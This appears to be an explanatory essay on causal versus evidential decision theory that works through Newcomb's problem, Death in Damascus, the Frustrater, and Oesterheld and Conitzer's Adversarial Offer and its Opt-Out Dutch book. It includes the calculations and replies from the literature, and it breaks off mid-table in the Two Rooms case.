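# How predictors can exploit causal decision theory, and how learned agents differ

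## Two ways to value a choice that has been predicted

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome given that one performs it. The two views favour the same act in most choices, but they differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The best-known case is an act that somebody has predicted beforehand. A predictor with information that correlates with the agent's choice can design bets in advance that look profitable to a follower of CDT but lose money on average. Such predictors are more realistic when the agent is software. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that people rarely meet exact copies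 of themselves or oracle-like forecasters, whereas other parties can copy or inspect an AI system's code and weights.

### Newcomb's problem

The dispute grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent who cares only about money faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

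| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy; he wrote only of "enormous confidence", as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, sets it at 90%, meaning that whichever act the agent performs, there is a 90% probability that the predictor foresaw that act. An evidential decision maker supposes each act in turn and asks what the boxes would then probably contain:

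One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin, and would still favour it with a far worse predictor. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis shows that one-boxing comes out ahead exactly when the credence (degree of belief) that the million is there is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If the predictor is equally good at foreseeing either act, its accuracy only has to exceed 50.05%.

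A causal decision maker reasons that the money is already either in the box or not. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is there, before considering which act it will choose. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

The value of p still depends on what the agent expects to do. Someone who trusts the predictor and expects to one-box will think the million probably there. With q for the credence that one will one-box, p = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which gives these causal values:

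| Agent's credence in one-boxing | Credence that the million is there | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |

Causal and evidential decision makers may agree on every number in the table but compare different ones. A causal decision maker compares the two values within each row, and two-boxing has the higher value in every row. An evidential decision maker compares across rows, weighing the $900,000 that a convinced one-boxer expects against the $101,000 that a convinced two-boxer expects.

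### The two formulas and the do-operator

In general form, the evidential expected utility of an act A is

EEU(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) · V(A, K)

and its causal expected utility is

CEU(A) = Σ Pr(K) · V(A, K)

where the sum runs over states K that the world might be in, and V(A, K) is the value of doing A in state K. Pr(K | A) is a conditional credence, held on the supposition that one performs A. Pr(K) is an unconditional credence, held before updating on which act one performs. The formulas differ in nothing else.

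The causal formula works only when the agent's choice can't affect which state is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. With "pass" and "fail" as the states and unconditional credences as the weights, the formula would always favor not studying. This is a mistake because studying affects whether he passes. Lewis fixed the problem by letting K range over *dependency hypotheses*, each of which is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent now does. "I pass if I study and fail if I don't" could be part of one hypothesis, and "I pass either way" could be part of another. The student can't influence which hypothesis is true, so the formula can safely weight them by unconditional credences.

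Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. On one, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000. On the other, taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000. "The forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" are not dependency hypotheses, because they depend on the act. Once the forecast has been made, changing the act would make a correct forecast wrong. If someone used these states anyway and gave "right" an unconditional credence of 0.9, the causal formula would return the evidential values, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

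Computer scientists usually express the same idea with Judea Pearl's *do-operator*. In Pearl (2021), *Causation and Decision Theory*, the agent maximises utility weighted by the probability that each outcome would occur if one performed do(X = x), that is, acted to make X equal x. To compute this probability, one writes a causal model in which an equation determines each variable from its direct causes, then replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation alone. By contrast, when one only observes that X equals x, the equation for X stays in place, so one can reason backwards from X to its causes.

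In the model of the boxes, the agent's predisposition influences both its decision and the predictor's forecast, which together determine the payout. MacDermott and colleagues write the evidential value as E[U | D = d] and the causal value as E[U | do(D = d)], where D is the decision and U is the utility. Under conditioning, the decision is evidence about the predisposition, and therefore about the forecast and the million. Applying do(D = d) cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the decision, so the decision carries no information about the forecast, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

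This cut is where a follower of CDT drops the correlation. The agent can fully trust the predictor. Its beliefs still include the correlation, so p rises and falls as the agent's expectations about its choice change. But the agent doesn't use the correlation when it compares one act with the other.

### Why causalists drop the correlation

Ordinary cases make this look sensible. Pearl observes that if conditional probabilities guided action, patients would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of storms. Going to the doctor is a sign of illness, but staying home doesn't cure it. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow describes the causalist's complaint that followers of EDT choose acts that bring good news about the world, even when other acts would make the world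 better.

Evidentialists have an answer to some of the medical cases. In the "smoking lesion", a standard example, a genetic lesion disposes people both to smoke and to get cancer. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Some of its proponents extend it to Newcomb's problem and conclude that EDT favours two-boxing after all. However, the defence requires agents to know their own beliefs and desires well enough that their choice gives them no new evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, EDT and causal decision theory may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Schemes to take money from a predictable agent rely on such a predictor.

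Gallow gives a variant, closer to the original puzzle, that supports the causalist intuition. Suppose the predictor pays either the million or nothing into the agent's bank account the day before the choice, and the agent can't look at the balance. The agent then chooses whether to take $1,000 from a table. Leaving the money there doesn't increase the balance, but an evidentialist will still leave it because doing so is good evidence that the balance is large. Readers who find that absurd should probably take both boxes in the original problem, since nothing relevant has changed.

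### Death in Damascus

Two-boxing has the advantage of being stable, since an agent who has decided to take both boxes still thinks, on reflection, that taking both is best. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case in which the agent's decision is not stable. A man in Damascus knows that Death is coming for him at midnight. He can stay or go to Aleppo, and he survives only if Death looks for him in the wrong city. Death is good at predicting where he will be. If the man decides to stay, he has evidence that Death will look in Damascus, so Aleppo seems safer. If he decides to go to Aleppo, Damascus seems safer for the same reason.

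Gallow gives a version with money, in which a predictor with 80% reliability leaves $100 behind whichever of two doors, black or white, it does not expect the agent to open. If b is the agent's credence that he will open the black door, his credence that the money is behind it is 0.8 − 0.6b. In causal terms, the black door is therefore worth $80 − $60b and the white door $20 + $60b. Both are worth $50 when b = ½. Once he is sure he will open the black door, it is worth $20 and the white door $80, so his choice looks $60 worse than the alternative. By symmetry, the same happens if he settles on the white door. Neither door is *ratifiable*, meaning that neither still looks best once the agent assumes he has settled on it. An evidential decision maker values each door at $20 and is content with either.

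Gibbard and Harper's case is awkward for CDT, but regret of this kind is not in itself a loss. The man in Damascus cannot avoid choosing where to be at midnight. The agent at the doors pays nothing to play, wins $20 on average, and could not have expected more by settling on the other door. A stronger objection needs a case in which the agent gives up something he could have kept.

### Expected loss, sure loss and Dutch books

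*Exploitation* here means getting an agent to accept a loss that it could have refused at no cost. The loss may be certain, so that the agent ends up poorer whatever happens, or only expected. A $10 ticket with a 5% chance of paying $100 has an expected loss of $5, although its holder will sometimes win.

The classic way to guarantee that an agent loses is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together ensure a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it won't. By those credences, 60 cents is a fair price both for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells both for $1.20 and pays out exactly $1 whether or not it rains. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the general theorem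 that if the odds at which someone will bet break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse theorem, which says roughly that no such set exists if the odds obey the axioms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that anyone can avoid the "sure" loss by declining to bet, so a Dutch book is best read as exposing a defect in the agent's attitudes, not as a forecast of bankruptcy. Followers of CDT may have credences that obey every axiom of probability. To take money from such agents, a bookmaker has to exploit the way they turn credences into choices.

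In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) remark that a sure loss is arguably a more convincing objection than an expected loss, because the two camps disagree about what an expectation is. A bet with a negative expected value by conditional credences may have a positive one by unconditional credences, and a causalist can insist on acting on the unconditional figure. This reply doesn't work against a sure loss, which is a loss whatever credences are used.

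### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The oldest complaint against two-boxers is that they end up poorer. One-boxers mostly leave with a million dollars and two-boxers mostly with a thousand, hence the taunt that Lewis reports: if two-boxers are so smart, why ain'cha rich? Bad luck doesn't explain the gap, because over many rounds against a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers average about $900,000 and two-boxers about $101,000.

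Lewis's answer, which he shares with Gibbard and Harper, is that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already absent when they chose. The predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally, so irrationality was "richly pre-rewarded". James Joyce's 1999 reply, as Oesterheld and Conitzer summarize it, is similar. If we hold fixed whether the money is in the box, a follower of CDT makes the best of the situation and a follower of EDT does not. A causalist can grant that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the forecast, since the disposition would influence what the predictor does, but by the time the boxes are on the table it is too late to have that influence.

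Lewis called the argument a standoff and did not think the reply would move a one-boxer. He argued that a predictor cannot do to evidentialists what Newcomb's predictor does to causalists. If a predictor credibly announced a million for whoever makes the choice that EDT condemns, that choice would become excellent evidence of a million, and EDT would then favour it. The evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that predictors can enrich the irrational, except by surprise.

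The two sides disagree about which comparison is fair. In Gallow's dialogue, the causalist comes to distinguish between the wealth people inherit from the predictor and the wealth their choices create. A two-boxer finds $101,000 on the table on average and takes all of it, while a one-boxer finds $901,000 and leaves $1,000 behind. This is a reasonable way to judge an investor with a rich father, but it can rank a choice higher even when the people who make it end up with less. Suppose envelope Y always holds $20, and envelope X holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor foresaw the choice of Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y get $20. The dialogue's measure still favors taking X, because those who take X would have averaged only $10 more by taking Y, while those who take Y would have averaged $70 more by taking X. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling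 perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often declare one theory the better performer without defining performance, and Newcomb's problem supports his complaint.

A loss that the agent could have refused is harder to explain away than a missed prize. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that for any decision theory, one can invent a problem that pays people simply for following a different one, so every theory misses out on a prize somewhere. But such a problem does not by itself make anyone hand over money when walking away would cost nothing. The reply that there were no millions to be had also doesn't help an agent who already had the money when the offer came. In practice, someone who never expects to meet Newcomb's predictor can ignore the missing million, but if followers of CDT will voluntarily lose money to another party, that party has a reason to seek them out.

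Newcomb's problem is not such a case. A two-boxer who foresees that the opaque box will probably be empty won't pay much to play. If the predictor is nearly perfect, they will pay at most about $1,000, which they get back from the transparent box. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore designed the Adversarial Offer, in which a seller who has predicted the buyer's choice offers boxes for sale, and the buyer is free to decline.

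## An offer that takes expected money from a causal decision maker

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, priced at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer knows all the rules. He cares only about money, is neutral towards risk, and has no coin or other source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

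| | She predicted B1 | She predicted B2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted that choice and left the box empty. The box therefore holds 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, and he pays $1 for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer calculate that the seller gains an average of $0.25 per sale, and the buyer could have avoided this expected loss by declining the offer.

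### Why a follower of CDT buys

CDT weights the seller's possible predictions by unconditional credences. Let p1 and p2 be the buyer's credences that she predicted B1 and B2, and let p0 be his credence that she predicted no purchase. The proof has five steps:

1. She made exactly one of these predictions, so p0 + p1 + p2 = 1.
2. B1 is full unless she predicted B1, so his credence that B1 is full is p0 + p2. Likewise, his credence that B2 is full is p0 + p1.
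3. These two credences add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2, which equals 1 + p0 and so is at least 1.
4. Two numbers that add up to at least 1 can't both be below ½. He must therefore have a credence of at least ½ that some particular box is full.
5. The causal expected utility of buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Declining is worth $0, so a follower of CDT buys. The proof holds whatever he expects himself to do, although his expectations affect which box looks better to him. The next table assumes that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions.

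| What the buyer expects to do | Credence that B1 is full | Credence that B2 is full | Causal value of B1 | Causal value of B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | 25% | 87.5% | −$0.25 | $1.63 |
| Buy one or the other, at even odds | 56.25% | 56.25% | $0.69 | $0.69 |
| Buy nothing | 87.5% | 87.5% | $1.63 | $1.63 |

If the buyer is sure that he will take B1, he prefers B2. If he is sure that he will decline, he would rather buy either box, because he thinks the seller has probably predicted that he would decline and filled them both. So none of his three options is ratifiable.

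Once he pays, he knows which box he chose and comes to agree with the seller that it is probably empty and worth less than a dollar. He can foresee this regret, which lets Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the offer to a second scheme in which he pays the seller in advance not to make the offer.

An evidential decision maker buys neither box. Conditional on buying B1, he assigns a 25% probability to its being full, so the purchase has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Buying B2 has the same expected value, and declining is worth $0.

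A causalist can deny that −$0.25 is the value of buying, but the seller's profit doesn't depend on which expectation should guide action. If her accuracy is as stated, she will make about $250 from a thousand sales to such buyers.

### How accurate the seller must be

The seller can make money with much less than 75% accuracy. A seller with no insight at all could pick one of the two boxes at random to fill, and the buyer would then choose the empty one half the time. Suppose she does slightly better than this, so that when he buys a box, she has foreseen it with probability ½ + ε. Let x be the prize in dollars. The scheme has to meet two conditions:

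- The buyer must want a box. Some box is worth at least ½x − 1 to him, which is positive if x > 2.
- The seller must profit. The box he buys holds (½ − ε)x on average, which is less than its $1 price if x < 2/(1 − 2ε).

Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) meets both conditions, and such prizes exist whenever ε is above zero. The range is $2 to $4 at 75% accuracy and $2 to about $2.04 at 51%, where a prize of $2.02 earns the seller about one cent per sale on average. She doesn't need to predict refusals accurately, because a follower of CDT never refuses.

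Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the game to rock-paper-scissors, where most people fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. They cite an online bot that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. The bot had an edge even though its opponents presumably wanted to be unpredictable, and the seller needs only a slight edge.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper stops at two boxes, but a short calculation extends their result to n boxes. Let each box cost $1, let the buyer take at most one, and let the seller put x dollars in every box that she predicts he will not take. His credence that box i is full is 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is his credence that she predicted box i. Added up over all the boxes, these credences come to

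n − (p1 + p2 + … + pn) = n − 1 + p0

which is at least n − 1. He must therefore have a credence of at least (n − 1)/n that some particular box is full. That box is worth at least x(n − 1)/n − 1 to him, so he buys if x > n/(n − 1). If the seller foresees his purchases with probability a, the box he buys holds (1 − a)x on average, so she profits if x < 1/(1 − a). A prize that meets both conditions exists exactly when

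n/(n − 1) < 1/(1 − a), which simplifies to a > 1/n.

A random guess among n boxes is right with probability 1/n, so the seller again only has to predict better than chance. With ten boxes and 20% accuracy, for example, she can offer a prize of $1.20. A follower of CDT will value some box at least 8 cents above its price, but he will lose 4 cents on average by buying.

Adding boxes lets a seller profit with lower accuracy, but a weak predictor still earns little per sale. If the seller sets the prize just above n/(n − 1) dollars, her average profit per sale is close to (na − 1)/(n − 1) dollars, which is 50 cents for two boxes at 75% accuracy and about 11 cents for ten boxes at 20%.

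### The Frustrater

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells use nearly the same arithmetic in a case where nobody sells anything. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the two boxes.

| | Frustrater predicted A | Frustrater predicted B | Frustrater predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
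| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* proves that CDT never favours the $40 envelope. The proof uses one dependency hypothesis for each way of dividing the money between boxes A and B. The boxes contain $100 in total on every hypothesis, so their causal expected utilities also add up to $100, whatever the agent's credences. At least one box therefore has a causal expected utility of $50 or more, which exceeds the envelope's $40. But if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and otherwise expects the agent to take the other box, people who take a box average $10, so EDT favours the envelope.

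A CDT agent gives up $30 on average here, but he leaves no poorer than he came. Whether the $30 is a loss or a missed gain depends only on who owns the envelope at the start. If the agent owns it and the Frustrater offers to trade him a box for it, the agent will pay $40 for a box that holds $10 on average. The Adversarial Offer is the better test of exploitation because the agent pays with his own money from the start.

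Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks that the envelope appeals to people because they dislike risk. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose the agent squares each such probability, and has a credence of 50% that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25% for each box. Each box is then worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25, which is less than the envelope, so the agent can take the envelope while still using only unconditional credences. Solomon grants that this doesn't work for all credences, since an agent who is sure enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope will still prefer a box.

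The same caution would not make a buyer safe in the Adversarial Offer. If he squares his credence that a box is full, he values at least one box at ¼x − 1 dollars or more, where x is the prize, so any prize above $4 will tempt him. The seller can offer more than $4 and still expect a profit if her accuracy exceeds 75%. Without the buyer's risk aversion, she would only need an accuracy above 50%.

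### Whether the offer is unfair to CDT

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, uses "opportunity defence" for the reply that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. A causalist might similarly call the Adversarial Offer unfair.

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct a problem against any decision theory, here called XDT. An agent must choose between a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, which holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it and nothing if XDT permits taking it. Followers of XDT get $1,000 instead of $2,000 if it recommends the transparent box, and nothing instead of $1,000 if it recommends the opaque one. If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, and a theory that requires taking the transparent box does at least as well. A rival's better result in some problem is therefore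 weak evidence against CDT.

Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories don't face the same problem because, if they know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about what the opaque box contains. A causalist could say the same about buyers and refusers in the Adversarial Offer. But exploitation doesn't require comparing two agents. The buyer does worse than he would have done by declining, and he knew what declining was worth before he chose. In Skalse's problem, if XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers are at least sure of getting $1,000.

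The objection depends on an account of which problems are fair. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) informally calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. The Adversarial Offer seems to meet this definition, because the seller fills the boxes according to which purchase she expects and would treat any predictable buyer the same way, whatever decision theory the buyer follows, if any. However, Newcomb's problem is also fair by this definition, and causalists dispute that it is fair. *Functional Decision Theory* also acknowledges a technical difficulty with the definition. A game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular agent will always punish that agent, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour.

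A causalist standard is a harder test. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells argues that we can infer rationality from wealth only when the people we compare had equal opportunities. In his version of the problem, an observer puts the million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers will be richer, but only because of their eye color.

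Opportunities are also unequal in the Adversarial Offer, since the seller fills both boxes for people she expects to decline and only one for people she expects to buy. But this can't explain why buyers do worse. People who decline end up with exactly $0 whatever the seller predicted, so the extra full box doesn't benefit them. Buyers could also have had $0 by declining, and they always had a full box available to buy.

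A causalist can still point out that anyone who declines could have made $2, because at least one box is full whatever the seller predicted. But buyers miss out on more, $2.25 on average, because three times in four a buyer gets the empty box when the other would have left him $3 better off.

Spencer and Wells remove the inequality in the Semi-Frustrater. An agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty, and pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor puts the $100 in the box it expects the agent not to choose, and is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. For either button, using the right hand pays $5 more whatever the boxes contain, so CDT favours the right hand. Agents who press with the right hand average $15, while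 those who use the left average $50. Everyone chooses in a room containing exactly $105, so the opportunity defence does not apply. The case also makes the causalist's dominance argument harder to defend, since even Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, think that using the left hand is the rational choice.

### Whether such cases are outside CDT's scope

A causalist might instead say that CDT was never meant for choices that somebody has predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit they have little to say in reply, but they expect few decision theorists to like this position, because Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best, also involves a predicted choice.

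Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory (EDT), came to argue that Newcomb problems are not decisions, because the agents in them have too much evidence about how their acts correlate with the state of the world. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, rejected this on behalf of causalists. In Joyce's view, deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, and Newcomb problems are genuine counterexamples to EDT. A causalist who agrees with Joyce can't dismiss the Adversarial Offer merely because it contains a predictor.

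Spencer and Wells apply the causal rule more narrowly, only where the agent can know that some option has the highest causal expected utility and would still know it after supposing that he will choose it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem passes this test, but no option in the Frustrater or the Adversarial Offer does. The test gives a principled reason to treat the cases differently, but accepting it means conceding the critic's main point, since the agent then needs another rule for unstable cases. Borchert and Spencer argue in *Newcomb, Frustrated* that it is hard to find a theory that favours both two-boxing and the envelope. Elsewhere, Borchert recommends looking at decision rules for agents with imprecise credences.

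Unstable choices of this kind can arise without a mysterious predictor. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can take highway A, highway B or a ferry. He believes that other commuters think as he does, so whichever highway he picks will probably be the slow one. In their version, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, so a commuter who thinks the two highways are equally likely to be clear would take the ferry under CDT too.

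The case matches the Frustrater if the ferry takes 40 minutes, the clear highway 20 and the jammed one 50. The expected times for the two highways always add up to 70 minutes, so at least one must be 35 minutes or less, and CDT favours driving. But if the highway the commuter chooses is jammed 80% of the time, driving takes him 44 minutes on average, 4 minutes longer than the ferry.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes a different version of the scope objection. He thinks that Newcomb's problem could happen with a moderately accurate predictor and that people should then take both boxes, but he doubts that anyone could set up an unstable problem without fantastic technology. In his example, a two-stage variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can press a button to switch between one box and two until the choice becomes final at a moment he can't foresee. Each tentative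 choice makes the other look better, so an agent who applies CDT to whole strategies keeps pressing the button, and his final choice is in effect random. Neal concludes that a rule against randomising would exclude CDT itself. He adds that even 80% accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail.

The same reasoning would apply to a buyer who wavers between B1 and B2. If his final choice were truly random, the seller would be right only half the time, and at a prize of $3 he would gain 50 cents on average. But the seller needs only a slight edge, not 80% accuracy, and the rock-paper-scissors results suggest that people who try to be unpredictable often fail. Neal's argument is also about human beings, whereas a seller who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note.

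If the seller predicts by running a copy of the buyer, however, she may undermine the proof's assumption that the buyer is sure his choice can't affect what is in the boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a version of the offer that is equivalent to running four simulations of the agent and filling the boxes only if all four act alike. An agent that can't tell whether it is one of the simulations must consider that its choice may determine what the seller does, and CDT takes that effect into account. The proof still holds if the seller predicts from records of past purchases, because these give the buyer no reason to think he is a copy.

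## From an expected loss to a sure loss

A causalist can object that the buyer's average loss of 25 cents in the Adversarial Offer is calculated with the wrong expectation, but that objection doesn't apply to a sure loss. If the seller never made mistakes, the buyer would already be sure to lose money, because every box she sold would be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a seller who is right only 75% of the time can also guarantee herself a profit if she approaches the buyer a day early.

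### Paying to avoid the offer

In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she won't make the offer if he pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay. The buyer knows the whole arrangement, but he can't bind himself on Monday to a particular choice on Tuesday.

| Monday | Tuesday | Result for the buyer |
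|---|---|---|
| Pay $0.20 | No offer | −$0.20 for certain |
| Refuse | Buy a box | −$1 or +$2, with an average of −$0.25 |
| Refuse | Decline both boxes | $0 for certain |

A follower of CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which one. He thinks whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of being full, so he values Tuesday's offer at −$0.25. Paying $0.20 on Monday to avoid it seems better to him, so he pays. He is then $0.20 poorer whatever the boxes contain, although he could have refused both Monday's and Tuesday's offers for free.

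The seller would prefer him to refuse on Monday, since she makes 25 cents on average from a sale. If he accepts, she gives up 5 cents of expected profit in exchange for certainty. She can charge any fee below the buyer's expected loss, and she can increase that loss by making the prize smaller. If her accuracy is a and the prize is just above $2, the buyer expects to lose almost 2a − 1 dollars, which limits her fee to about 50 cents at 75% accuracy and about 2 cents at 51%.

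The seller could instead sell the box first and then offer to undo the sale for a fee, but this may fail if the buyer knows about the refund in advance. Once he has paid, he thinks his box is worth 75 cents, so he would gladly return it for 90. If he foresees this, he knows that buying a box will just cost him 10 cents, and he may decline at the start. The seller can't keep the refund secret, because Oesterheld and Conitzer require the buyer to know all the rules. Foresight doesn't protect the buyer from the Monday offer, which he pays for because he foresees what he will do on Tuesday.

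### Why the buyer's valuation changes overnight

The buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday, and his credences about the boxes can stay the same. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to buy B1 or B2, and that when the seller is wrong, she is equally likely to have made either of the other two predictions. On Monday, he values the Tuesday offer as follows:

| What the seller predicted | His credence | Chance that he will buy an empty box | Value of facing the offer |
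|---|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | 43.75% | 6 in 7 | −$0.57 |
| He buys B2 | 43.75% | 6 in 7 | −$0.57 |
| He buys nothing | 12.5% | 0 | +$2.00 |

The average of these values, weighted by his unconditional credences as CDT requires, is −$0.25. The third column reflects the correlation between the prediction and his purchase, because it shows what he will probably do on Tuesday given each prediction the seller might have made.

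On Tuesday, he uses the same credences to value buying B1 at 0.4375 × (−$1) + 0.5625 × $2 = $0.69. The calculation no longer uses the third column. He now treats buying B1 as an option he has whatever she predicted, rather than one he is more likely to take if she predicted it.

On Monday, the buyer applies the do-operator to Monday's act, which cuts the causal arrows leading into it. Tuesday's act keeps its arrows, so it still carries information about his predisposition and therefore about the boxes. He treats it like any other uncertain event, such as another person's purchase. On Tuesday he cuts the arrows into Tuesday's act instead, so he no longer treats it as evidence about the boxes.

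Followers of CDT also change their minds in Newcomb's problem, where they would pay to commit to one-boxing before the predictor studies them but take both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the predictor's observation explains this change, because after it the agents can no longer influence what is in the opaque box. In the Opt-Out scenario, the seller has made her prediction before either choice, so the buyer can't influence what is in the boxes on Monday or on Tuesday, and the only thing that changes is which of his acts he regards as present.

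Someone who uses EDT on Monday would also pay that day if he expected to use CDT on Tuesday. If he refuses Monday's offer, he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. Someone who expected to use EDT on Tuesday would refuse Monday's offer, whether he used CDT or EDT on Monday, because he would expect to decline the boxes and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the Dutch book is possible because the agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday, not because he uses CDT on Monday.

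In another of the paper's examples, the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, makes the Monday decision. She can't choose for him on Tuesday, so paying 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes is a sensible precaution. When the buyer makes the Monday decision and pays, he is likewise protecting himself from his own later choice.

### Whether the bookmaker knows too much

A bookmaker who knows which horse won can take money from people who don't, but this doesn't show that they are irrational. So philosophers usually require that the bookmaker in a Dutch book know no more than the agent. The seller seems to break this rule, since she has information about what the buyer will choose.

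Oesterheld and Conitzer answer by separating the seller from the predictor. A third party predicts the choice, fills the boxes and hands them over closed. The seller never looks inside, so she knows as much about their contents as the buyer does. She can still offer to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents, and a follower of CDT will pay.

The third party knows more than the buyer, and the contents of the boxes reflect that knowledge. But the buyer knows how accurate the prediction is, and on Monday he takes it fully into account. He loses 20 cents whether the boxes are full or empty, so the sure loss doesn't depend on their hidden contents.

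### Two Rooms and the Guaranteed Principle

Spencer reaches a similar result in a different way, using a principle about which decisions a rational agent would want to face. A decision *guarantees* a sum if the agent knows that some particular option would yield that sum. It *forces* a sum if the agent knows that every option would yield it. According to Spencer's Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent always prefers a decision that guarantees some sum to one that forces a smaller sum.

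The argument for the principle is that extra options never make a decision worse for a perfectly rational agent. If a decision that forces him to take $40 gains further options, he should like it at least as much as before, because he can still take the $40. He prefers a forced $40 to a forced $35, so he should also prefer the enlarged decision to the forced $35.

Someone with a brain lesion that makes him pick the worst available option has good reason to want fewer options, so Spencer restricts the principle to agents who fully expect to choose well. He also assumes that they care only about money, that their goals will not change, and that they will not lose information.

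In Spencer's case, Two Rooms, an agent who enters Room 1 receives $35. If he enters Room 2, he faces the Frustrater, the predictor who divides $100 between boxes A and B to thwart whoever takes a box. But he can take the envelope instead, which contains $40. The principle therefore requires him to prefer Room 2, because he can guarantee himself more there than he can get in Room 1.

An agent who knows that he always follows CDT will prefer Room 1. He knows that inside Room 2 he would take a box and not the envelope. If he thinks the Frustrater is almost perfectly reliable, he expects to leave Room 2 with almost nothing. Spencer also gives figures for a more ordinary predictor:

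| Where the $100 is | Agent's credence | Chance that he takes the full box | Value of entering Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in A | 40% | 20% | $20 |
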